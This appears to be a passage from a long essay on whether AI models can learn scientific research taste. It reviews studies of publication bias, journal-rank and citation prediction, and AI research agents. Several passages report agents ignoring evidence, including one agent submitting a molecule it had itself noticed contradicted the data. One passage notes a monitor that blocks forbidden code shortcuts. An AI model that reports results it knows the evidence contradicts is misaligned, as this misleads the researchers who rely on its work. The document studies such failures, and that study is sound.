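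The original authors did report the practical reason for their choice, which was that the matrix raised accuracy on a standard test from 60% to 98%. But a student who read only the first paper could conclude that researchers find good designs by deriving them. The real sequence was closer to borrowing a matrix, finding that it worked very well and working out why a year later.

Papers also leave out accidents. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, had accidentally left some small networks training for days instead of hours. The networks had long since memorised their examples, but when the researchers came back, some had suddenly learned the general rule. The abstract of the resulting paper on "grokking" describes a study of how networks generalise on small artificial datasets and doesn't mention the accident. The judgment worth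 learning was to look closely at a run that most people would have deleted.

### A battery material and what its literature omits

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, turn this complaint about papers into an argument about AI. Their example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry ions through a battery in place of the usual liquid. They say that experienced researchers know three things the published record leaves out:

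- Some recipes for garnet-type electrolytes regularly produce unwanted second materials.
- Some measurements of high conductivity come from the shape of the sample and not from the material.
- Several groups have tried certain families of materials and quietly dropped them.

The first is implementation know-how, the second is a judgment about which results to distrust, and the third would help someone choose a project. Bisht and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't document particular cases.

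Their argument has four steps:

1. Journals favour conclusions over the process behind them, successes over failures, and ideas that fit current theory.
2. A model trained on papers learns only from what remains, and neither more papers nor a search tool can restore what no paper contains.
3. The discarded part is where researchers notice an anomaly, rethink the problem and try something else.
4. So a model trained on this record cannot learn how and when to abandon a hypothesis.

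The laboratory studies support the first step's claim about process, but they don't settle how many failures are missing. The second step is true of papers, but language models also train on code, forum threads and memoirs, where people do describe giving up on ideas. The "cannot" in the last step is therefore too strong. A model might also learn to abandon hypotheses by testing its own and seeing them fail.

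Better evidence supports a weaker claim, that the missing material would help. Bisht and colleagues describe work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022), who trained models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. When they changed the training data to favour successes as heavily as the published literature does, the correlation between predicted and real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Toniato and colleagues (2025) started with a model that correctly predicted 52.9% of reactions in one family. Further ordinary training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%, while reinforcement learning on the same 22 plus 748 artificial failures raised it to 58.6%. The training method changed along with the data, so the failures may not explain all of the difference. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better than reinforcement learning.

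In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose a broader version of this experiment, which would compare a model trained on what worked in a field with one trained on both what worked and what didn't. The chemistry results are a small step towards that, but they concern predicting reactions, not deciding which ones are worth studying. The most direct evidence on choices is still Gong and colleagues' finding that advice drawn from code histories predicted researchers' next decisions better than advice drawn from finished papers.

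### Why a model kept a hypothesis that its results did not support

Bisht and colleagues cite *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025) to show how missing failures affect a model. Ding and Li gave ChatGPT-4 a simplified version of a famous problem that François Jacob and Jacques Monod solved, which was how genes in the bacterium *E. coli* control the production of an enzyme that breaks down lactose. The model had to work out what three genes, P, I and O, did. In a simulated laboratory, gene I blocked production by a chemical signal, gene O blocked it physically, and gene P did nothing. One of the researchers ran the experiments the model proposed and reported the results to it.

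The model proposed five hypotheses at once and then twelve experiments at once. One hypothesis was that P switched production on, as it does in the textbook account of these genes. The results didn't support this, but the model neither revised the hypothesis nor asked for another experiment. It never tried the simplest test, a cell with a single set of genes and a faulty P. It stated its conclusions with high confidence. Ding and Li gave it 1 point out of 4, against an average of 1.67 for people who did the same task in a 1997 study.

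The model did fail to abandon a hypothesis, as Bisht and colleagues say, but they attribute this to the absence of failed tests from its training data, which Ding and Li did not investigate. Ding and Li used one model in two sessions on consecutive days in April 2024, never varied the training data, and blamed the failure on a lack of curiosity and imagination. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.00, so many people did no better than the model. An equally good explanation is that the model had learned the textbook answer so thoroughly that it gave that answer even when the question had been altered, in which case more records of failed experiments might not have helped.

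Newer agents make similar mistakes in much larger studies. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%. One agent retrieved a list of twenty candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed without looking at the list. Another noticed that its proposed molecule should give a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three, but submitted it anyway.

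In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers edited the data behind benchmark questions to support a different answer. Agents followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the researchers removed the evidence altogether, agents often reported that the data didn't support an answer and then gave the original one. Missing negative results seem unlikely to explain this, because the agents had already spotted the problem. Training that rewards giving an answer seems a likelier cause, though the experiment didn't test for it.

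Another result, from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), suggests that some of this behavior depends on how people set up the agent. An agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. Under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence, agents completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to verdict, with no new training on failures. The agents could record changes of belief when the procedure required it, though those changes weren't necessarily wise.

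Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to produce answers people prefer also pushes the models towards familiar ideas. They asked twelve models to propose hypotheses extending recent papers. For the materials papers, the effective number of distinct ideas in ten hypotheses rose only from 2.9 when one model wrote them all to 3.6 when ten different models wrote one each. They didn't compare the models before and after that training, so the narrowness could also come from text that all the models were trained on.

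### What a paper is for

The usual defence of the paper is that it is meant to justify a claim. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, why others should accept it. A chemist who wants to know whether a new electrolyte conducts well needs the measurements and the method, not the fact that the idea came up in a seminar. A history of every abandoned recipe would make the information she needs harder to find.

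Philosophers disagree about how neatly discovery can be separated from justification. *The discovery of archaea* describes a dispute about the theory behind Ding and Li's task. Kenneth Schaffner argued that its discoverers deduced it from experimental results, so that discovery and justification followed a single logic. Marcel Weber examined the historical evidence and concluded that the reasoning that produced the theory differed from the reasoning that supported it. Jacob himself called the formation of ideas "night science". Yanai and Lercher (2019), in *Night science*, think that it has a method too, though scientists rarely discuss it.

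Some of the history also helps a reader judge whether the claim is true. Suppose each of the filtering team's twelve filter settings had an independent 5% chance of beating unfiltered text by luck. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A reader who saw only the best setting would badly underestimate the role of luck. The team guarded against this by making six new runs with the winning setting, but a reader who didn't know about the other settings couldn't tell that the new runs were necessary.

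The defence doesn't help someone who wants to learn how to choose, because it explains why the paper is the wrong document for her without offering another. Length is also less of a problem than it seems. She doesn't need a record of all forty of the team's runs, only of its dozen or so decisions. That might fill two pages, and even two hundred wouldn't be too long for a model.

Even then, she would see only one team's path. She could learn why the team dropped the easy-pages-first idea after ten runs, but not whether it would have worked on an eleventh.

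## The view that the public record already contains the judgment

Supporters of this third view think a model can learn a field's taste from the record of which papers its members publish, rank and cite, even if nobody states that taste. An editor, for example, may be unable to say what makes a paper worth publishing, but every issue of her journal shows what she chose, and a field's members make thousands of such choices a year. Supporters can accept that this taste is collective tacit knowledge and deny only that a learner has to join the community to acquire it.

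### Guessing a journal's rank from a pitch

The best evidence for this view comes from social science. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether a model could tell from a short description of a study how prestigious a journal had published it. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, for example, the *Academy of Management Journal* is in the top tier and the *Journal of Managerial Psychology* is in the bottom one.

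A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the journal and the authors. One pitch proposes testing whether employers think less of job applicants who list video gaming on a CV than of those who list volleyball. Gong, Li and Zhou say that the pitches leave out methods too, but they asked the model for the methodological approach, and the gaming pitch describes a two-by-two experiment.

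For each field, they fine-tuned small models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches, each labelled with its tier. They tested the models on other articles, all published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would score 25%. The table compares the best fine-tuned model in each field with the best model without this training.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
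|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, Gong, Li and Zhou also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best fine-tuned model and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading general models. The comparison with the experts isn't quite fair. Their figure covers only 89 of the 120 pitches, because the researchers dropped ties, and each pitch had only about three expert ratings. And the experts were rating the quality of each idea, whereas the fine-tuned model had been trained on 4,479 examples of the exact labels it had to predict.

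The general models' low scores are also misleading. Six of the eleven never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, so the models may have known roughly which ideas were better without knowing where management scholars draw the lines. A second test supports this. When the models had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, four general models scored between 74.0% and 78.7%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, one of the four, scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. So ordinary pretraining had already taught these models much of the ranking, and fine-tuning added less than the four-tier scores suggest.

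The fine-tuned models might also have learned to recognise topics. The bottom tier includes specialised and regional journals and some that don't really belong to the field, such as the tourism journals in the sociology list. A model could learn that pitches about hotels rarely come from a leading sociology journal, and classify them correctly without judging the idea. The psychology list contains journals that mainly publish reviews, such as *Psychological Bulletin*, and a pitch for a review is easy to tell from one for an experiment.

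Gong, Li and Zhou reply that if surface cues were enough, models without the training would not have stayed so close to chance. But a model would also need training to learn which topics go with which tier, so this doesn't rule out the shortcut. When they cut the management pitches to between 40 and 60 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped only from 55.0% to 49.2%, though a smaller model's dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%. Some of what the larger model learned therefore doesn't depend on the wording of the full pitch, but it could still depend on the topic, which a short pitch also reveals. The management models averaged between 32.4% and 37.9% on the other seven fields, so most of what they had learned applied only to management. We would expect this whether they had learned that field's taste or a list of its favourite topics.

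### What the experts' disagreement implies

The 48 experts hardly agreed with one another. The usual measure is Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree (*P*ₒ) with how often they would agree by chance (*P*ₑ):

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.047. If they had used the four tiers equally often, two experts would have chosen the same tier about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A measure that gives credit for near misses was higher, at 0.307. Like the general models, the experts roughly agreed on what was better and worse but set the boundaries between tiers differently.

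Gong, Li and Zhou conclude that taste is partly a property of institutions. Any one reviewer's verdict is noisy, but a model trained on thousands of outcomes can average much of the noise away. It learns what usually happens to a certain kind of pitch, whereas an expert judges one pitch at a time.

The experts may also have disagreed because a pitch contains too little information to judge. Reviewers of real manuscripts, who see the data and the writing, agree somewhat more, with an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 earlier studies. Averaging reviewers' judgments removes only the errors they don't share. If most reviewers in a field overrate a fashionable theory, a model trained on their decisions will overrate it too.

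Given this disagreement, a developer who paid a few experts to label ideas would get very noisy training data. Choosing the experts more carefully might not help, because neither career stage, confidence nor familiarity with the topic predicted which experts were accurate in this study.

### Why written reasoning did worse

Gong, Li and Zhou also tried reinforcement learning in management. The model wrote out its reasoning, chose a tier and received a reward of 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring one and 0 otherwise. The reward was also 0 if its reasoning pointed to a different tier from its answer. The model reached 40.3%, well below the 55.0% to 59.2% reached by models fine-tuned directly on the labels.

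They think this happened because the judgment is tacit. People sometimes make worse holistic judgments when they have to explain them, and a model that must reason before choosing a tier may lose a pattern it could have recognised directly. GPT-5.5, which they had not trained, also did slightly worse across the eight fields with extended reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%).

The training method offers a simpler explanation. Direct fine-tuning gives the model the correct tier for every example. Under reinforcement learning, a model that gets no reward for answering "strong" learns that the answer was wrong, but not which tier was right. The partial credit also encourages safe guesses. A model that can't distinguish the tiers would average 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40 by always answering "strong", but only 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325 by always answering "exceptional". The test gave no credit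 for near misses. The researchers added hints for hard examples during training but didn't test other reward schemes, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from this one.

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning has worked on a similar problem. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models to predict which of two papers would be cited more. Because there were only two possible answers, marking one wrong also identified the right one. The study also had far more data. Its result makes it unlikely that explaining a judgment always worsens it.

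### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million papers from arXiv, a public archive of preprints. They paired papers from the same narrow subject and about the same date, so that a paper would not have more citations just because it was older or in a busier field. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 80 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

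The model saw the titles, abstracts and dates. In testing, it judged each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open model, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%. Here too, a strong general model had already learned most of what can be learned from the citation record.

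The training also raised the model's accuracy on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gain was almost the same on papers published after the original model's release, which it could not have seen during pretraining.

What the model learned carried over less well to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained it only on computer science, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. A model trained on all the arXiv fields improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on biology papers, but that test had only 160 pairs. The model's accuracy at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%, but those pairs were easy because the researchers took papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings.

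Gong, Li and Zhou object to citations as a training signal because they build up over years, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and don't yet exist when someone has to decide whether to pursue an idea. Tong and colleagues had anticipated some of this by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers on closely similar topics. The gains persisted in both tests, at 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. They did not match papers by journal, so prestige could still explain some of the result. Journal tiers have the same problem, since they measure prestige directly.

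Tong and colleagues define taste as both predicting success and proposing good ideas. They used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas. A panel of three general models, told to pick the idea that would be cited more, chose this model's ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, that model still won 73.0% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the proposed research.

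### One researcher's taste

A model that learns what a field likes may still give poor advice to a particular researcher. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of research proposals to train a system and 10 more pairs to test it. The system scored every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality, then learned how much each researcher cared about each criterion and when that researcher made exceptions.

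Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and the personalised system recovered more of those conflicts than a version that only changed the weights on the criteria. But overall, personalisation made little difference. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the system scored 0.693 with personalisation and 0.680 when it assumed everyone had the same taste. The test had only 70 comparisons, so that gap amounts to about one comparison.

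Fan and colleagues trained their system's shared taste on the judgments of a panel of language models, not directly on the public record. They explain that computer science has public reviews but quantum research has little beyond votes on a website called SciRate. The panel judged proposals with knowledge of what happened later, and the system learned to predict those judgments from the proposals alone. The study also used 100 simulated researchers, half of them based on the publication histories of real ones. The direct evidence of human taste came from the seven researchers' 175 comparisons and from a trial in which 20 researchers in four fields explored proposals. The trial compared the personalised system with a language model that only read each researcher's history. When the two ranked proposals differently and the researcher showed more interest in one choice than the other, the researcher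 favoured the personalised system's choice 68% of the time.

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a "taste" score for 300 papers in six disciplines from publication databases, without using any human judgments of the papers' merit. Citations make up 29.5% of the score and the journal's standing 15.3%. Another 10.1% depends on how many authors a paper has and how many countries they work in, which has little to do with whether the idea was good.

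The models that Gao and colleagues tested usually did better when they could look up this information. Claude Fable 5 and three Qwen models, for example, scored between about 20 and 33 out of 100 without the database tools and between 47 and 52 with them. With the tools, the test measures how well a model can read a paper's record rather than predict it. On the three parts of the score meant to measure semantic novelty, conceptual innovation and disruptiveness, the models' ratings had almost no correlation with the official ones. Either the models can't recognise originality or the formulas don't measure it, and nobody can tell which without expert ratings. Gao and colleagues say adding such ratings is a natural next step.

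### What success in publishing leaves out

Journal tiers and citations measure how a field received a paper. A famous journal can publish a false result, and a useful one can go uncited for years. The pitches in the social science study left out the results, so the models could not have been judging whether a finding was true. Gong, Li and Zhou accept that a journal tier is a proxy for the field's opinion, not for merit. They also warn that models trained on these records may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant theories. They want journals to use the models for sorting and have people review the uncertain cases. On average, the models' most confident tenth of predictions matched the journal's tier 94.6% of the time.

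Reception also reflects a judgment made late in a project. Each pitch in Gong, Li and Zhou's study summarizes a finished paper, although they describe their models as judging ideas before any outcome exists. The paper's authors may have changed the question after seeing the data, as psychologists often admit to doing. A proposal from the first week of a project would be vaguer, and it might describe an idea that turned out not to work.

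Neither dataset includes projects that researchers considered and never started, or abandoned before writing anything up. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are known only for the options that someone chose to try. If the filtering team had used one of these models, it might have predicted that a paper on filtering would attract more citations than one on a faster training algorithm. It could not have helped them work out whether the four-point gain came from leaked test questions, or decide whether to stop in week seven, because its training data contained no examples of such decisions.

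Gong, Li and Zhou say it is also an open question how far the journal result extends beyond social science, since journals, citations and replication work differently in the natural sciences. Tong and colleagues covered physics, mathematics and computer science, but used citations instead of journal tiers. They acknowledge that citations are imperfect and that taste may involve more than predicting and proposing influential work, such as judging whether an experiment is feasible.

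### Public records of work in progress

Some public records include work that a field rejected. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, publishes the reviews, scores and authors' replies for rejected submissions as well as accepted ones. A reviewer who asks for more random seeds shows which result she distrusts and what would change her mind. Reviews are closer to a working researcher's judgment than citation counts are, and they include reasons. But reviewers see only finished, submitted work, and they sometimes ask for experiments to protect a paper from criticism, not because the answer would be interesting.

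Code histories preserve the order in which a team tried things, which is why Gong, Gu and colleagues could extract decisions from them. In code review, contributors to a public software project may also reject a proposed change and explain why, leaving a dated record of the option and the reason. Most of these discussions are about whether the code is correct, fast or easy to maintain, so a model would learn more implementation know-how from them than research taste.

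A few teams have published their training logs. In 2022, Meta released the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When the model's error rose sharply, the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier saved copy. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. The engineers wrote these entries before they knew whether their fixes would work. But these decisions were about keeping one expensive run going, and Meta had chosen what to train before the log began.

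Stanford's Marin project, which has been developing language models in public since 2025, comes closer to recording research taste. Contributors describe an experiment and its purpose in a public thread before running it. Others can criticise the plan, and contributors post the results in the same thread even when the idea fails. A thread can therefore contain the situation, the plan, the reason and the outcome, which make up most of a decision record. It is less likely to include ideas that the contributor dismissed before opening it. Marin is also only one project, and its threads contain very little text compared with the published literature.

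The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight processors. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025, and each record comes with its code and log. A developer could show a model the early records and test whether it can pick out the changes that led to the later ones. But the list contains mostly successes, and the contest's goal is fixed, so the model would not have to choose what to work on.

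Researchers also publish advice. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming described asking chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a guide to machine learning research in 2020. It recommends working towards a specific goal rather than looking for ways to improve on existing papers, and setting aside a fixed share of time for side ideas. A model can easily repeat advice like this, but the advice rarely comes with the cases it is based on, and a student who follows Hamming still has to work out which problems are important.

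## The view that AI agents can learn judgment from their own experiments

An agent that runs experiments and learns from the results might not need much of a human record. It could acquire judgment as the filtering team did, by making choices and seeing the results, but far more often. If that works, the lack of failures in published papers would hardly matter, because the agent would soon have many of its own to learn from.

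Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the general case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Sutton also presented it in a recorded talk, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). They argue that developers have nearly used up the best human data, and that a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't yet know and may inherit their mistakes. For example, a model trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and could have learned better only by making predictions and seeing them fail. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that keep learning for months or years, with rewards based on measured results, such as the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of a plan.

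### Why Go was easier than research

The precedent comes from the board game Go. Silver led the team behind AlphaGo, which studied human games before it played against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and saw no human games. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search used these estimates to look ahead and pick a better move. After each game, training adjusted the network's estimates to better match the search's choices and the actual winner. In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had learned from its own games the judgment that Go masters take many years to acquire and can't fully explain.

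Go has several features that research lacks. A program can try out a move with almost no computation, because the rules determine the resulting position exactly. Every game ends with an undisputed winner, and there are never more than a few hundred legal moves. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength, so the task gets harder as the player improves.

The filtering team had none of these advantages. Each run used scarce machine time, and a four-point gain might have been luck. Nobody gave the team a list of possible ideas or a series of increasingly difficult problems. The team also had to decide what counted as success, whereas the rules of Go define winning.

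### A robot chemist with a fixed goal

Scientists can build some of these features into laboratory research. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) described a robot at the University of Liverpool that searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot weighed out solids, added liquids, shone light on the samples and measured the hydrogen.

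A Bayesian search algorithm chose the mixtures. It used the results so far to predict how much hydrogen each untried mixture would produce and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. It then favoured mixtures with high predicted output or high uncertainty. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the starting ones. According to ChemistryViews, a person might have needed months for a similar study, but the team took about two years to set up the system.

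The robot learned which experiment to run next, which is part of research taste. But people had chosen the ingredients, hypotheses and measure of success, and what the algorithm learned applied only to those ingredients. Language-model agents can propose changes that nobody listed in advance, and they can learn from the results in three ways.

### Search with a score

In the simplest method, the agent proposes a change, runs it and keeps it if the score improves. It then proposes another change to the best version so far. The agent learns from execution feedback, which is any output from running code or an experiment, such as errors, logs and measured results.

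Anthropic's automated alignment researchers work this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behavior, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

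1. Read the survey and the results so far, and rank a few possible methods.
2. Describe the best one in a short paper, before seeing any results.
3. Get approval from a monitor that checks the code for forbidden shortcuts.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and post the result on a shared forum.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

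For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

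Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, which suggests that they didn't need help choosing a method. But they still benefited from human writing. In a test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. Nearly all (98%) of their methods for sycophancy were variations on one approach that built on published work. People had also already decided which behaviors to fix and how to measure them.

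### Written memory

Search by itself improves what the agent is working on, not the agent. Anthropic's agents began every attempt in a fresh session and relied on a memory file of what they had tried and how it had scored. An agent with a good memory can use past results to judge an experiment before running it.

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, tested this on public logs of an AI system trying to improve the code from 39 machine learning papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of its changes helped, but from the sixth round on, only 43% did. Their method stores one line for each experiment, recording the change and whether it worked. Before the next run, the agent proposes several changes, and a language model compares them in pairs after being shown the most similar past attempts. The model judges each pair in both orders, and the result counts only if the two judgments agree.

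Without memory, the verdicts were right 82.8% of the time at the start of a project, but only 56.9% once three or more changes had succeeded. The short, relevant memory raised the later figure to 83.5%, while showing the model the whole history raised it only to 70.8%. With the short memory, the model gave verdicts on 77% of the late pairs, down from 85% without memory. If we count every missing verdict as wrong, accuracy still rose from about 48% to 64%. In live tests totalling 4,000 training runs, the method produced better final results from the same number of runs.

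This is good evidence that records of outcomes help an agent choose its next experiment, although all the records came from the same project. A simple rule may be enough for part of the choice. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) replayed recorded experiments on industrial recommender systems and let agents pick which to run next. Rotating through the types of experiment in a fixed order, with the agent choosing only within each type, was competitive with letting the agent choose the type too. But the replay had results only for experiments that someone had chosen to run, so it has the selective labels problem.

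Other systems carry lessons from one problem to the next. *LegoSR* (2026) describes an agent that looks for equations to fit scientific data. One of its lessons is that a particular method found the right form of equation in 65% of earlier runs on noisy, one-dimensional data. This is mostly implementation know-how, though a researcher might call it experience.

### Changing the model's weights

Memory leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning can build the lessons into its weights instead. A program runs a batch of the model's ideas, and a common method compares each idea's reward, *r*, with the rest of the batch:

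*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes ideas with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried this with Qwen3-30B on two problems: improving a method for teaching mathematics to a small model, and training a small language model faster. On the mathematics problem, the average score of the model's ideas rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. But the score of the best idea in each round didn't rise over time on either problem.

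The model had learned to propose low-risk ideas. On the faster-training problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. An idea that always scores 0.50 has a higher average reward than one that scores 0.70 half the time and otherwise crashes, so the training favours the first. A researcher looking for a breakthrough would often prefer the second, because she can discard the failed runs and keep a successful one.

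Search did better on the same two problems, with stronger models whose weights stayed fixed. It raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course achieved. It cut training time on the other problem from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was about two minutes.

Training on outcomes may work better when it includes failures as well as successes. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated laboratories for training agents, learning from successful attempts alone produced only small gains.

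### Whether experience carries over to new problems

If agents are acquiring judgment, experience with one problem should improve their choices on another. Several 2026 studies have tested this, with mixed results.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related machine learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and another started each task afresh. All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience. A quarter of the way through a task, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a substantial gain from experience, of 7.6 points. Most of these comparisons used a single pair of runs.

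The early lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from starting with a better one. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for both, no agent kept an advantage. Starting with a better solution can reflect a better choice of approach, but reaching one sooner looks more like know-how. The agents didn't become better at deciding what to do next. Written notes didn't reliably help either. For two agents, notes from unrelated tasks improved the final result about as much as relevant notes did.

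In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven models with and without experience. About halfway through a task, they erased what an agent had learned but kept its current solution. The next solution was usually worse than when the agent kept its experience, so experience did help within a task. They also had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on the average score ranged from a loss of 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose runs with a score of zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking its work and undoing bad changes, which are useful habits but don't help an agent recognise a promising idea.

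Experience can also make an agent worse. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four self-improving systems learn from scientific tasks and then tested them on 20 new ones. Half of the 24 resulting versions did worse overall than the systems they started from, and the changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%.

Two lessons from that study show how what a system learns can help or hurt it on later tasks. One system had been misled by complicated models that looked better than they were, so it adopted a rule of submitting the simplest option when several were nearly tied. It later had to predict how much carbon dioxide an ecosystem would exchange with the air, given the weather. With only three years of data, the options all looked nearly tied, so in two of its three runs it submitted a historical average that ignored the weather. Another system learned on chemistry tasks to make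 its own checks resemble the final test, which helped it on physics tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data.

Both lessons are about which results to trust, so they count as research taste. The second worked because the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, while the first lacked a note of when it applied. Knowing when a lesson applies may itself take judgment. Lessons can also go out of date, as they would in a fast-moving field. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested general-purpose agents on everyday tasks. Their success rate fell from 46% to 26% as the number of outdated examples in the conversation rose from one to ten, but stayed between 97% and 100% when the examples were still valid.

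### A thousand experiments a day

The hope that agents will outlearn people depends heavily on how quickly outcomes arrive. Suppose a researcher finishes two projects a year, one after the other, and learns at the end of each whether it was a good choice. Suppose also that an agent runs 1,000 one-hour experiments a day, which would take about 42 machines running around the clock.

| | Outcomes known in the first year | Chances to learn and choose again |
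|---|---|---|
| Researcher with two projects | 2 | 2 |
| Agent, outcome known after an hour | 1,000 × 365 = 365,000 | up to 24 × 365 = 8,760 |
| Agent, outcome known after six months | about 182,500 | 2 |

The first two rows overstate the agent's advantage because they compare its experiments with the researcher's projects. If a project takes 1,000 experiments, the agent finishes one project a day, or 365 a year, which is still about 180 times as many as the researcher.

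With a six-month delay, the agent makes 182,500 choices before it learns whether the first was any good. It then has many examples to learn from, but it can correct its approach only as often as the researcher can. This also assumes that judging an outcome takes no time. If a person had to spend an hour judging each of the 182,500 outcomes, the work would take about 91 people a full year. If each experiment ran for six months, the 42 machines would complete only 84 a year.

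### Cost, delay and overfitting

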